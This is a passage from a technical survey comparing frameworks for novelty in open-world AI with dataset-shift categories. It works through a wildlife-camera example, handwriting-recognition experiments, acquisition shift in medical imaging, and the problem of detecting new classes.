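An "imperceptible" novelty may still leave some trace in the observation, because the definition requires only that the dissimilarity stay at or below δ_o. If the new apple is slightly redder than the old variety, it would count as an observation novelty under a low enough threshold. The case in the third row of the table can occur when an agent is more sensitive than the evaluator's threshold and flags the apple, or when it flags the apple by luck.

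Boult and colleagues use *regret* to separate harmless novelties from harmful ones. Regret is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best possible action. World regret takes the true state into account, while observation regret considers only what the sensor delivered. A novelty with almost no regret is *managed*. If the new apple costs the same as the old variety, confusing them does not matter. In the pole-balancing simulation, a moderate change in the force of each push causes a good agent no loss. In a *nuisance* novelty, the two kinds of regret differ substantially. If the new apple costs twice as much, the shop loses money even though the scale has made the best choice possible from that picture. Boult and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid such cases or allow for them in the scoring, since otherwise they penalise an agent for not using information it never had.

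### New writers, characters and backgrounds

*Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2021) applies the framework to handwriting. The world consists of handwritten pages, and the perceptual operator is a camera or scanner, possibly followed by a program that extracts features from the image. The three tasks are transcribing the text, identifying the writer, and identifying the overall appearance of the page, such as a clean scan or antique paper. The novelties for these tasks are, respectively, characters, writers and appearances that were missing from training.

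Their examples of the named types are more varied than the fruit scale examples. A document's history is imperceptible to a camera, though a human examiner may know it. Noise during scanning can produce a faux novelty. A text in a new language that uses the same alphabet is a managed novelty for an agent that only has to transcribe characters. A stain that the agent keeps reading as a letter is a nuisance novelty.

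The first experiment used two collections of handwriting, IAM in English and RIMES in French. Prijatelj and colleagues divided the English writers into two halves. Writers from one half appeared in both training and test data, while the other half supplied new writers for testing. For the appearance task, they altered the images and trained the agent to recognise clean, noisy and antique pages, with mirrored and blurred pages as examples of the unknown. A different kind of mirroring appeared only in validation and testing, and inverted colours appeared only in the final test.

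The agent used a neural network for transcription, with one extra output for "novel character". For the other two tasks, it used a classifier that labels an input "new" when no known class is probable enough. The results below are for the best image representation tried with that classifier, a summary of the edge directions in each image.

| Task | Correct answers | Correct on whether anything was new |
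|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 95% of characters | 97% of lines |
| Writer | 65% | 87% |
| Appearance | 79% | 64% |

The 97% partly reflects the agent's training, so it overstates how well the agent detects unfamiliar characters. Many of the "new" characters were scratched-out words and accented French letters, and the agent had trained on examples of both labelled "novel". For appearance, the second figure is lower than the first, but it should be at least as high, because an agent that names the right class, or correctly answers "new", must also be right about whether the page is new. Prijatelj and colleagues presumably scored the two differently, so comparing them is unreliable.

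The second experiment was much larger, with about 55,000 tests. Each test was a stream of 512, 768 or 1,024 lines of text that began with lines from 50 known writers and then introduced one type of novelty: unknown writers, altered letters, new pens or new backgrounds. Prijatelj and colleagues varied when the novelty began, how often it occurred and how hard it was to spot. They drew on 1,696 familiar lines and about 49,000 novel ones, and ran each set of conditions with the lines in several orders.

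They compared the open-world agent, which can answer "new writer", with closed-world agents that have no means of handling novelty.

| | Familiar lines | Novel lines |
|---|---|---|
| Characters correct, closed-world | 85% | 47% |
| Characters correct, open-world | 82% | 62% |
| Writer correct, closed-world | 99% | 24% |
| Writer correct, open-world | 72% | 22% |

In transcription, the open-world agent scored 3 percentage points lower than the other agent on familiar lines and 15 points higher on novel ones. In identifying writers, it did worse on both. Having the option to answer "new writer" seems to have hurt its performance, but the two agents also used different models, which may explain part of the gap. More than half of the novel lines came from known writers, with only the pen or the background changed. On those lines, the agent had to notice the change and still name the familiar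 writer.

Prijatelj and colleagues inverted the pixel values of the letters, which gave a clear case of a novelty that is both ignored and managed. The agent did not flag the altered lines as novel, and it identified the writers no less accurately.

The study simplifies the framework in ways that affect what it can show. World novelty depends on the labels in the data, so a writer is new if the training set has no page by that writer. The training set serves as the experience record and stays fixed, so the hundredth line by a new writer is as novel as the first, although under the formal definition it would no longer be novel. Prijatelj and colleagues also treat observation novelty and agent novelty as equivalent, because they take the agent's state to be its predicted label. With only two kinds of novelty instead of three, the results cannot distinguish a new writer whose handwriting looks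 familiar from one whose unusual handwriting the agent failed to notice.

They also describe observation novelty as a difference from the agent's own stored experience, although the framework that two of them, Prijatelj and Scheirer, helped write places the record outside the agent. The distinction is evidently hard to maintain in practice, but it matters less here because the evaluator and the agent had the same training set.

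### Langley's list of changes

The definitions above can be used to judge whether something is novel, but not to produce novelties. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, starts instead with a description of the environment and a list of the ways it can change. His example is an unmanned underwater vehicle, designed for shallow coastal water, that enters an unfamiliar region. He describes environments using four elements, each of which can undergo *transformations*.

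| Element | What it includes | A change the vehicle might meet |
|---|---|---|
| Spatio-temporal setting | Space, and quantities that vary across it | Stronger currents |
| Structures | Objects, their categories and their attributes | Unfamiliar kelp that fouls the propellers |
| Processes | Physical events, the effects of actions, and perception | Chemical reactions near a volcanic vent that degrade the batteries |
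| Constraints | Natural laws, goals and social norms | A higher priority for collecting samples |

This is a *constructive* theory, because applying the transformations to a known environment generates new environments. Langley called for a formal language in which researchers could write down such changes and trace paths through the space of possible worlds, but he did not supply one.

Langley treats perception as one of the environment's processes, so distorted sonar and new chemistry both change a process. For Boult and colleagues, distorted sonar may affect only the observation, while new chemistry changes the world. Langley's categories are more useful for deciding what to alter in a simulator, and those of Boult and colleagues are more useful for working out why an agent failed to react.

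Langley also hoped that the categories would help predict difficulty. He hypothesised, for example, that agents recover more easily from changes to structures than from changes to processes. But drawing on the experience of SAIL-ON, DARPA's novelty programme, Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) report in *Introduction to open-world AI* that there is still no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, and that difficulty depends heavily on the agent.

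Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, supplied the kind of formal language Langley wanted. They separate changes to how an environment works from changes to its starting conditions or scoring. The chess examples that Holder and colleagues use for SAIL-ON's own list of novelty types illustrate the difference. A rule that capturing a piece also removes one of your own changes how the game works, while swapping the rooks and bishops at the start changes only the starting conditions.

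Molineaux and colleagues define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has experienced. They object that under the definitions of Boult and colleagues, two agents cannot meet the same novelty unless their past experience is identical. An evaluator can easily give two classifiers identical experience by training them on the same data, but this is harder with agents that explore, because their own actions determine what they encounter.

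*NovelGym* (2024), a simulated world for testing agents, combines the two ideas by defining transformations of the environment and treating their novelty as relative to the agent. Flipping the layout of a room is a novelty for an agent that navigates by a fixed map, but may not be one for an agent that measures its surroundings with a laser. This seems the most practical approach, because experimenters can repeat a transformation exactly and still judge its novelty separately for each agent.

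### Does a list of changes describe a closed world?

Boult and colleagues argue that any constructive theory must be incomplete. If we define a set of worlds and an enumerable set of transformations between them, the definitions already contain everything we can generate, and the result is a closed world. They call their own theories *implicit*, by analogy with geometry, where an equation can define a shape even if nobody has a procedure for drawing it. Similarly, a dissimilarity function can identify a novelty that nobody knew how to construct. A constructive model can be consistent with their definitions, but they do not require one.

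The argument is sound, but it establishes less than it seems to, because a list that is closed for its author can still be open for an agent that has never seen it. SAIL-ON relied on this. According to Holder and colleagues, the evaluation teams built generators of novelties for games and image recognition, and a firewall kept the details from the teams designing the agents. The designers could not prepare for specific changes, even though the changes came from a list. The secrecy also made the results difficult for peer reviewers to verify. Holder and colleagues concede that true open-world tasks are the ones nobody has considered yet, and no generator can supply those.

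A constructive theory also does not have to be finite. The language of Molineaux and colleagues includes an operation that creates new objects, so the number of objects can grow without limit. This answers only part of the objection, because an infinite list of changes can still omit those the language cannot express.

Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, rejects the assumption that open-world learning has to be unconstrained. Learning from limited experience is possible only if something narrows the range of hypotheses, and an agent adapting to a sudden change has very little experience to learn from. This is a good reason for an agent to assume that changes will take certain forms, but a weaker reason for an evaluator to test only those forms, since real changes may take others.

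The charge also applies to some extent to the framework of Boult and colleagues. Their evaluator does not have to list the possible novelties, but does have to specify a world space and a dissimilarity function. If the world states for the camera contain only species and body length, a disease that affects neither cannot be a world novelty, even if it kills many animals. Boult and colleagues warn against deciding too confidently in advance what matters to a task. An implicit theory still has an advantage, because a human evaluator can look at something nobody anticipated and judge it to be unlike everything in the record. But if the world space cannot represent the difference, the evaluator has to enlarge it first, which under the framework produces a different theory of novelty.

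## Translating between the two descriptions

Both methods depend on which variables we include, so a fair comparison must use the same variables for both. For the camera, four are enough: the world state w, the observation x, the label y and the agent's state s.

### One distribution over four variables

Let w contain the species, true size and health of the passing animal. The species determines the label, the camera turns the animal into a reading, and the classifier turns the reading into an answer. The joint distribution is then

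P(w, x, y, s) = P(w) P(y|w) P(x|w) P(s|x).

The factor P(w) is the mix of animals, P(y|w) is the labelling rule, P(x|w) describes how the sensor behaves, and P(s|x) describes how the agent behaves. The formula assumes that the classifier receives only the reading. Summing over w and s gives P(x, y), the distribution that the standard categories of shift describe.

World novelty is mainly a claim about the support of P(w). If the experience record is long enough to cover everything that was possible in training, a state w′ is a world novelty only if P_train(w) gives zero probability to every state within δ_w of it. (A shorter record can also lack something that was possible all along, so a first sighting does not require a shift.)

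Observation novelty is the same kind of claim about P(x). It can arise either because P(w) gains a state that produces an unfamiliar reading, or because P(x|w) changes so that a familiar state produces one.

Agent novelty depends only on whether s lies in N, so it involves no comparison with training. If a classifier has always flagged one fox in ten as unknown, it produces agent novelties at a steady rate without any shift. If the rate rises, either the classifier is receiving more unusual inputs or P(s|x) has changed.

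### The six changes in both vocabularies

To classify the six changes, suppose that D_w counts differences in species, size and health but not in the lens, that D_o compares single readings, and that the classifier outputs "unknown" when it gets no reading. The novelty columns refer to the first animal affected.

| Change | Factor that changes | Shift in sizes and species | World novelty | Observation novelty | Agent novelty |
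|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fewer deer | P(w) | Prior probability shift | No | No | No |
| 2. Overlapping sizes | P(w) or P(x given w) | Concept shift | No | No | No |
| 3. Wolverines | P(w) | New class | Yes | No | No |
| 4. Blank images | P(x given w) | Concept shift | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Disease | P(w) | None | Yes | No | No |
| 6. Software update | P(s given x) | None | No | No | Yes |

The first two changes are shifts but involve no novelty, because every kind of animal and every reading has occurred before. The last two are novelties that leave P(x, y) unchanged.

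Suppose the disease infects a fifth of the animals, whatever their species and size. Large-looking deer used to make up 0.54 of all animals, and all of them were healthy. Now healthy large-looking deer make up 0.432 of all animals and infected ones 0.108, which still adds up to 0.54. The totals in the other three cells of the table of sizes and species are also unchanged, so none of the three standard categories applies. The change is obvious in a distribution that includes health, where the probability of an infected animal rises from 0 to 0.2.

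The software update is similar. The classifier receives only sizes, so it can flag foxes only by flagging everything that looks small. The share of "unknown" answers rises from 0 to 0.42, with 0.36 coming from foxes and 0.06 from deer. P(x, y) stays the same because it does not include the classifier's answer, but P(s|x) changes.

Both cases pass the test for new content proposed at the start. A camera with diseased animals has the same P(x, y), in training and in use, as a camera where nothing has changed, but the novelty theory describes the two differently. Boult and colleagues have a similar case in their pole-balancing simulation, where a second, invisible cart never affects the first, so any novelty in it is imperceptible. In each case, someone who defends the distributional description can reply by adding the missing variable.

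The cause of the overlap in sizes is less obvious, because two events could have produced it. Suppose that before the change the camera measured every animal correctly, so that 90% of deer and 10% of foxes were large. The animals may have changed, so that 60% of deer and 55% of foxes are now large. Alternatively, the animals may be the same and the camera may have become unreliable, reporting "large" for 60.6% of large animals and 54.4% of small ones. The share of deer that look large is then 0.9 × 0.606 + 0.1 × 0.544 = 0.60, and for foxes it is 0.1 × 0.606 + 0.9 × 0.544 = 0.55. P(x, y) is the same in both cases, although the camera needs replacing only in the second.

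### Domain shift and the sensor

Storkey's 2009 classification could already separate these cases. In *domain shift*, the label y has a fixed relation to an unobserved input x₀. The learner receives x = f(x₀), and f changes between training and use. For example, if a new camera overstates every body length by 20%, f has changed but the animals have not. Dividing the readings by 1.2 restores the old inputs exactly, without new labels.

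If we write w for x₀ and π for f, this is a perceptual operator that changes over time, as in the preprint by Boult and colleagues. The idea appeared in the shift literature twelve years earlier.

A changed operator and an observation novelty can each occur without the other, though. Suppose a wiring fault makes the camera swap its "small" and "large" readings. The classifier's error rises from 10% to 90%, but neither reading is new, so there is no observation novelty if D_o compares single readings. Conversely, a 210 cm stag can produce a new reading on a camera that works perfectly. Balloch and colleagues blur this distinction when they summarise observation novelty as a change affecting the sensor, such as a deteriorating camera. Their own simulator treats sensors as part of the environment, so by their account all of its novelties are world novelties.

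Medical imaging has developed the idea of domain shift furthest. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) add a variable Z for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and treat the image X as an imperfect measurement of it. Y is the annotation to predict, such as a diagnosis or the outline of a tumour. They distinguish five kinds of shift, which correspond roughly to terms in general use.

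| Type | What changes | Closest general term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift | P(Z) | Covariate shift | Different ages or diets |
| Annotation shift | P(Y given X) | Concept shift | Less experienced annotators |
| Prevalence shift | P(Y) | Prior probability shift | A higher proportion of patients with the disease |
| Manifestation shift | P(Z given Y) | Conditional shift | The disease affects the body differently |
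| Acquisition shift | P(X given Z) | Domain shift | A different scanner or protocol |

Castro and colleagues say that including the anatomy separates cases that people would otherwise conflate, such as manifestation shift and acquisition shift. The overlap in sizes is due to manifestation shift if deer and foxes have changed in size, and to acquisition shift if the camera has become unreliable.

Several shifts can also occur together. In one of their examples, a team trains a model to outline brain tumours, using scans from a high-resolution research scanner and mostly older patients. A hospital then uses the model with weaker scanners on a more general population. This is both an acquisition shift and a population shift, and correcting the images would address only the acquisition shift.

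Castro and colleagues also give a practical test for the causal direction, which was hard to determine for credit card fraud. If digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation, the image causes the annotation. Editing a scan could change the outline a radiologist draws on it, but not the result of a biopsy. For the camera, the causal direction depends on whether y is the animal's species or the name a volunteer gives it after looking at the picture.

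If a new volunteer labels every fawn a fox, the result is a concept shift in an x-to-y problem, because P(y|x) has changed while P(x) has not. But the animals, the pictures and the classifier are unchanged, so none of the three novelty types applies unless the evaluator counts the labelling rule as part of the world.

In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) compared how changes in image acquisition and annotation affected a model that outlines brain lesions in multiple sclerosis. Their data came from 53 patients, four imaging centres and seven annotators. They estimated how the model would perform if only one factor changed, and averaged each factor's effect over the possible orders of change. The table gives the loss in Dice score that they attributed to each factor. The Dice score measures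 how well two outlines overlap.

| Comparison | Due to acquisition | Due to annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Between annotators | 1.6% | 7.4% |
| Between imaging centres | 6.5% | 2.6% |

The larger figure is in the expected column each time, but the estimates are rough, with standard deviations between 5.8 and 9.1 percentage points. The method also assumes that the researchers already know the causal structure.

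### Why the location of a change matters

Acquisition shift can directly affect patients. Doctors decide on follow-up for a lung nodule partly by its size. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) reports that a different reconstruction kernel, the filter that a CT scanner's software applies when it builds an image, can change the measured size enough to reverse the recommendation. Nothing flags an error, because the patient is the same and the model still detects the nodule.

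Knowing that the sensor caused the shift can make the repair easier. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021) describes a neural network trained on handwritten characters and then given distorted versions of them. The distortion changed the activity in every layer. Adapting only the first layer, which processes the raw image, returned the activity in all later layers almost to normal. A change in what the characters mean would probably be harder to undo by adapting that layer.

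Some recent work still treats scanner differences as covariate shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners and protocols as common causes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes acquisition shift as a change in the map from a latent variable to the image, but also lists different scanners as a common cause of covariate shift.

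The two descriptions are sometimes compatible. If images are detailed enough to reveal which scanner took them, and a radiologist can read images from both scanners equally well, a single P(y|x) may cover both. A single P(y|x) does not work for the unreliable camera, which changes P(deer|large) but not P(x). Because P(x) stays the same, the covariate weights would all be 1 and would not correct for the change.

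Confusing a changed scanner with a changed population can also lead to the wrong remedy. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that changes in image characteristics and changes in disease prevalence can have similar effects on a model's outputs. Methods that correct for the scanner fail if prevalence has changed, and simple recalibration for prevalence assumes that only prevalence has changed.

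Unlabelled readings cannot show which kind of shift has occurred, as in the earlier example where fewer animals looked large. In an example from *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026), the same sensor readings imply an average outcome of 2 if the measurement process has stayed the same, but 1 under covariate shift.

### Frequencies as part of the world

The table of six changes lists no novelty when deer become rarer, but this depends on treating each animal as a separate world state. Boult and colleagues concede that the world state can also include frequencies. They add that observation novelty can include distributional shifts, because its definition takes all past experience into account.

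To do this for the camera, we could treat a whole week as one world state. D_w could be the largest of the differences between two weeks in the share of deer, the share of deer that are large, and the share of foxes that are large. D_o could be the difference between the two weeks in the share of readings that are "large". We set both thresholds to 0.2 and assume that enough animals pass each week for chance to matter little.

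| Change | Largest difference in the world | Difference in readings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer deer | 0.40 | 0.32 | World and observation novelty |
| Sizes overlap because the animals changed | 0.45 | 0 | Imperceptible novelty |
| Sizes overlap because the camera became unreliable | 0 | 0 | No world or observation novelty |

So the framework can represent shifts in frequency if the evaluator builds frequencies into the states. In the last row, the classifier is wrong 46% of the time, but nothing in the world or the readings counts as new under the theory. To catch this fault, an evaluator would have to include the camera's condition in D_w or compare the readings with the animals' true sizes.

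### One space instead of three

Two members of the group behind the framework have since simplified it. Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, replace the separate spaces for the world, the observation and the agent with a single general definition. It has three parts:

1. A measurable space, meaning a set of possible states together with the subsets whose size we can measure.
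2. A dissimilarity measure, which may ignore differences that don't matter for the task.
3. A record of the states observed so far.

The world, observation and agent are each an instance of this definition, and functions connect them. A state is novel if it is not in the known set, which can be either an evaluator's record or the set of events the agent considers possible. In these terms, the software update has in effect removed foxes from the classifier's known set.

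This brings the framework much closer to probability theory. A probability distribution is a measure on a measurable space, so a distribution and a dissimilarity measure can both be measures on the same set of states. But the formal definition is stricter than the earlier one. It assigns a size to subsets, although the accompanying text describes a comparison between two states. The dissimilarity functions of Boult and colleagues compare pairs of states and do not have to behave like sizes.

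Prijatelj and colleagues then extend the idea from states to hypotheses about the process that generates the data. An agent has a set of known hypotheses, and it identifies a novelty when the observations falsify all of them. In the simplest case, each hypothesis is a string of symbols. The agent compares the observed string with each known string and rules out the known string at the first symbol that differs. If it rules out every known string, the observed string is novel.

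With random data, the agent can rule out hypotheses only at some chosen level of confidence. Suppose the camera's software has two hypotheses: 58% of animals look large in most months, and 45% do in the dry season. Then deer become rare, and only 26 of the next 100 animals look large. If the software gave the two hypotheses equal probability beforehand, Bayes' rule now favours the dry season by about 630,000 to 1. But a dry season would produce 26 or fewer large-looking animals in only about one in 10,000 such samples. Since even the better hypothesis fits the data poorly, the software should reject both and report something new.

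A Bayesian agent that only compares its hypotheses with each other would miss this, because its probabilities settle on the best known hypothesis even when all of them are wrong. Prijatelj and colleagues therefore add a separate check of whether the data are typical of any known hypothesis. They concede that their theory covers only how to identify novelty, not how to learn the missing hypothesis.

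On this account, the fall in the number of deer is a novelty even though every animal and every reading is familiar. A novelty is evidence that the data come from a process outside the known set, which is very close to what shift researchers mean by a change in distribution. One difference is that novelty is judged against everything the agent considers possible, not only the training distribution. An ordinary dry season is a shift from the usual months, but it isn't novel to software that already includes a hypothesis for it.

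### The charge of relabelling

These translations support the objection that novelty theories just relabel distribution shifts. For any novelty, we can add a variable that records the evaluator's verdict. If the verdict was always "familiar" in training and is sometimes "novel" in use, the distribution of that variable has shifted.

Dataset shifts can be translated into the terms of novelty theory just as well. If each state is a whole population, the dissimilarity is the difference between two distributions, and the threshold is zero, then every shift from the training distribution is a world novelty. So if easy translation showed that one vocabulary was empty, it would show the same of the other.

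Papers also differ on whether a temporary change counts as novelty. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* uses the term only for permanent changes and excludes one-off sensor errors, while Boult and colleagues allow a single transmission glitch to be an observation novelty.

The philosopher David Corfield argues in *Projection and Projectability*, a chapter of the 2009 book on dataset shift, that all learning faces covariate shift if we define "input variable" broadly enough. The inputs could include the time and place of each observation, which always differ between past and future cases.

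In the camera example, the overlap in sizes was a concept shift, but it becomes a covariate shift if we add the date to the inputs. P(deer|large, date) is 0.931 for every date before the change and 0.621 for every date after it. As a function of size and date, this probability is the same in training and use, and the only difference is which dates occur.

This is formally correct but useless. Computing the covariate weights would require dividing by zero, because the new dates never occurred in training. The old pictures contain no information about P(deer|large, date) for those dates unless we assume something about how it varies over time.

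Some added variables do help. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) describes a hypothetical model that predicts heart disease from features such as obesity. The model is trained on the general population and then used on recent smokers at a rehabilitation centre. Obesity relates to heart disease differently in the two groups, so this is not covariate shift. If smoking is the only unmeasured variable that differs, adding it to the inputs makes the problem covariate shift. Unlike the new dates, smoking also occurs in the training population, so a model can learn how it matters.

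A change in a single unobserved variable can produce many kinds of shift at once. *When Shift Happens* (2025) shows that if such a variable affects both the inputs and the label, a change in its distribution can alter P(x), P(y), P(y|x) and P(x|y) together.

Removing variables can also make a shift disappear, as it did with the foxes' winter coats. Corfield points out that if we drop information until every input looks the same, the input distributions always match, but the classifier can no longer tell the inputs apart.

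A freely chosen dissimilarity function has the same weakness. D_w could count any difference in date, which would make every animal a world novelty, or it could be zero for every pair of states, so that nothing would be one. Both functions satisfy the framework's formal requirements. Under the framework, the dissimilarity should depend on the task, but whoever chooses the function still has to know which differences matter.

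### Grue and the choice of variables

Insisting on simple variables does not rule out bad ones, as Corfield shows with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose that every emerald observed so far is green. A thing is "grue" if it is observed before some future time t and is green, or if it is not observed before t and is blue. Every emerald observed so far is therefore also grue. The same evidence supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", even though the second implies that emeralds first observed after t will be blue.

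Mentioning a time in its definition does not make "grue" artificial, because which definitions mention a time depends on which words we start with. If "bleen" means blue before t and green afterwards, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards. We therefore cannot choose between the two pairs of words by the form of their definitions.

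The camera example can be redescribed in the same way. An animal is a "dox" if it is a deer that passes before 1 January or a fox that passes later, and a "feer" if it is a fox that passes before 1 January or a deer that passes later. We can use these terms to compare an unchanged camera with one that develops the wiring fault on 1 January and swaps its two readings.

| From 1 January | Labels "deer" and "fox" | Labels "dox" and "feer" |
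|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | No shift | P(y) and P(x given y) both change |
| The camera swaps its readings | Concept shift | Prior probability shift |

Doxes used to be deer and are now foxes, so when nothing happens, the share of doxes that look large drops from 90% to 10%. When the camera swaps its readings, that share stays at 90%, and only the proportion of animals that are doxes changes, from 60% to 40%. The rule "large means dox" is still wrong 10% of the time, so someone who used these labels would see no reason to repair the camera.

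An evaluator could build the same oddity into a novelty theory by choosing a dissimilarity function that treats a fox in January as identical to a deer in December. Neither vocabulary formally rules out such choices.

Goodman argued that we trust "green" because it is *entrenched*, meaning people have used it successfully in past predictions. Corfield thinks more is involved. We know enough about minerals and optics to see no way that the time of first observation could affect an emerald's colour. Time does matter for leaves, so anyone who has seen only summer leaves would be wrong to expect green ones in November. Deciding whether to include the date as a variable therefore requires knowledge of emeralds and leaves, which neither P(x, y) nor D_w provides.

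People apply this knowledge before they calculate a distribution or a dissimilarity. Corfield points out that the makers of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, chose to discard information about who wrote each digit, when and where, and with what kind of pen. Unknown writers and new pens were two of the novelties in the handwriting experiments. Without variables for writer and pen, neither method could describe these novelties except through their effect on the images.

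Likewise, neither method can represent the disease without a variable for health. If both include health, the disease is a world novelty in one and a shift in P(w) in the other. Both methods can also represent the software update once the classifier's answer is among the variables. The claim that one vocabulary can express more than the other therefore makes sense only for a fixed set of variables.

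The best reply to the relabelling charge is that the novelty framework makes it harder to leave variables out by accident. An evaluator who follows it has to specify the world state, the sensor and the agent's states before classifying anything, whereas a shift analysis can start from x and y and leave out the rest. But Castro and colleagues bring a similar discipline to dataset shift by telling researchers to find out how people collected and annotated the data, and then to draw a causal diagram of the whole process. Their diagram covers the patient and the scanner, but none of their five shifts is a change in the model itself, like the one in the software update.

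## Handling classes and inputs that training never contained

The table of six changes listed the wolverines as a "new class" instead of placing them in one of the three standard categories, because those categories assume that the same inputs and labels are possible in training and in use. Several of the formulas that correct for shift stop working when an input or class has a training probability of zero.

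### What breaks at zero

Once wolverines make up 10% of the animals, the joint distribution is:

| | Looks large | Looks small | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 0.486 | 0.054 | 0.54 |
| Fox | 0.036 | 0.324 | 0.36 |
| Wolverine | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| All animals | 0.572 | 0.428 | 1.00 |

Adding wolverines to a test set of deer and foxes resembles prior probability shift, since the class frequencies change while deer and foxes look the same. But prior probability shift assumes that P(x|y) stays the same, and a class absent from training has no P_train(x|y). The Bayes correction also fails, because it would multiply the old probability of "wolverine", which is zero, by 0.1/0, the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old one. A real classifier has no output for wolverines, so the correction would only divide the probability between deer and foxes.

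Inputs can have zero training probability too. If a camera measures exact body length and no animal in training was longer than 190 cm, the covariate weight for a 210 cm stag is undefined, as it was for the new dates when we added the date to the inputs.

*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four cases by comparing the support of the joint distribution in training with its support in use. The two supports can match, the training support can be wider, the support in use can be wider, or they can partly overlap. Importance weighting gives the correct error in the first two cases. It always underestimates the error in the other two, because no training example can represent the part of the distribution that training missed.

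For the camera, weights based on both size and species are 0.9 for every deer and fox. The weighted training error is 0.9 × 10%, or 9%, but the actual error is 19% because the classifier also misnames every wolverine. Weights based on size alone are well defined, since both sizes occurred in training, but they give an error of 10.1%, which is far too low because P(y|x) has changed.

Fang and colleagues repair the method with a small set of labelled examples from the new conditions. They use the examples that resemble the training data to set weights for the old data, and add the rest directly to the training set. In a demonstration with points in four squares, the training data covered only two squares, and the new conditions supplied one labelled point per square. Ordinary weighting succeeded in one version of the task and failed completely in another, while the extended method succeeded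 in both. The method suits a deer collection that lacks fawns, but because the list of classes is fixed in advance, it could learn about wolverines only if the list already included them.

### One event, several names

Researchers in out-of-distribution detection, who try to flag inputs unlike the training data, often call the arrival of a new class *semantic shift*. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) treats semantic shift and concept shift as the same thing, defined as a change in P(y|x), and gives the example of a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. In transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned from one task for another, a task consists of a set of labels and a function that predicts them, so a new class means a new task. The paper mentioned earlier on safety assurance for autonomous systems uses a missing class as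 its example of label shift.

Each of these names partly fits the wolverines, because P(deer|large) falls from 0.931 to 0.850, the share of deer falls from 60% to 54%, and the set of labels grows by one. The confusion does harm when someone picks a remedy by name. Tamang and colleagues' definition of semantic shift also covers the overlap in sizes, where no new species appears and the classifier needs only new labels for deer and foxes. Someone who reads "label shift" may apply the Bayes correction, which cannot give wolverines any probability. It is clearer to report a new class as a new class and to report separately whether the known classes have changed.

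### A new class as part of a mixture

Distributions can represent a new class without difficulty if we include its label from the start and give it a training probability of zero. The distribution of inputs in use is then a mixture,

P_test(x) = (1 − a) P_known(x) + a P_new(x),

where a is the share of the new class, P_known describes the familiar classes as they now are, and P_new describes the new one. For large-looking animals this gives 0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.572.

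Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, used this mixture more than a decade before the novelty framework of Boult and colleagues appeared. They start with a sample of ordinary cases and an unlabelled sample that may also contain novelties, and assume that the ordinary cases have the same distribution in both. They prove that the best way to find the novelties is to train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. Dividing the mixture by P_known shows why:

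P_test(x) / P_known(x) = (1 − a) + a P_new(x) / P_known(x).

The inputs that have become more common by the largest factor are also the most typical of the new class. This holds for any positive share a of novelties, so we don't need to know a or what the novelties look like.

The usual alternative is to learn from ordinary cases alone and flag whatever is rare among them. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this is optimal only if novelties are spread evenly over the range of ordinary inputs. If many 80 cm badgers start to pass a camera that often records foxes of that length, a method that judges animals by length won't flag any of the badgers, even though the camera is now recording an unusual number of 80 cm animals.

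Theoretical results are mixed on whether an algorithm can learn to detect novel inputs without a sample of them. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that no algorithm can learn the task if it has to work for every possible pair of known and unknown distributions. Overlap between the two distributions is one source of the difficulty. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that the task can still be learnable despite overlap if the set of pairs is suitably restricted.

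### How much of the data is new

It is harder to estimate the share a than to rank the inputs. Even with unlimited data, P_known and P_test do not determine it. We can always reassign some ordinary animals to the new class and adjust P_new to match, until we reach a = 1 and every animal counts as new. The data fix only the smallest share that could explain the difference. If there are finitely many possible readings, this is

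a_min = 1 − the smallest value of P_test(x) / P_known(x).

Suppose the ecologist somehow knows that deer and foxes have kept their old ratio. The smallest value is 0.572/0.58, so at least 1.4% of the animals are new, though the true figure is 10%. The bound is low because the wolverines' even split between large and small is the same as a mixture of 86% familiar animals and 14% animals that always look small, and only the 14% changes the distribution of readings. Blanchard and colleagues call a new class *proper* if its distribution can't be written as a mixture that includes the ordinary one. For a proper class, the minimum share of new animals equals the true share.

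They also prove that, for continuous inputs, the only generally valid upper limit on the share of novelties is the trivial 100%. The new class can be arbitrarily hard to tell from the known ones, so even when a finite sample shows that novelties are present, it can't show that they are rare.

The calculation can also be badly wrong if the proportions of the known classes change. If deer fall to 20% of the animals and no new species arrives, the share of animals that look large drops from 58% to 26%. The formula then implies that at least 1 − 0.26/0.58, or 55%, of the animals belong to a new species.

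*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) studies how to adapt a classifier when a new class appears and the known classes change in frequency. Under *open set label shift*, both changes can happen, but the distribution of inputs within each known class, P(x|y), stays the same. The paper's motivating example is a diagnostic system that must handle patients with a new disease, such as COVID-19, while the prevalence of familiar diseases is changing.

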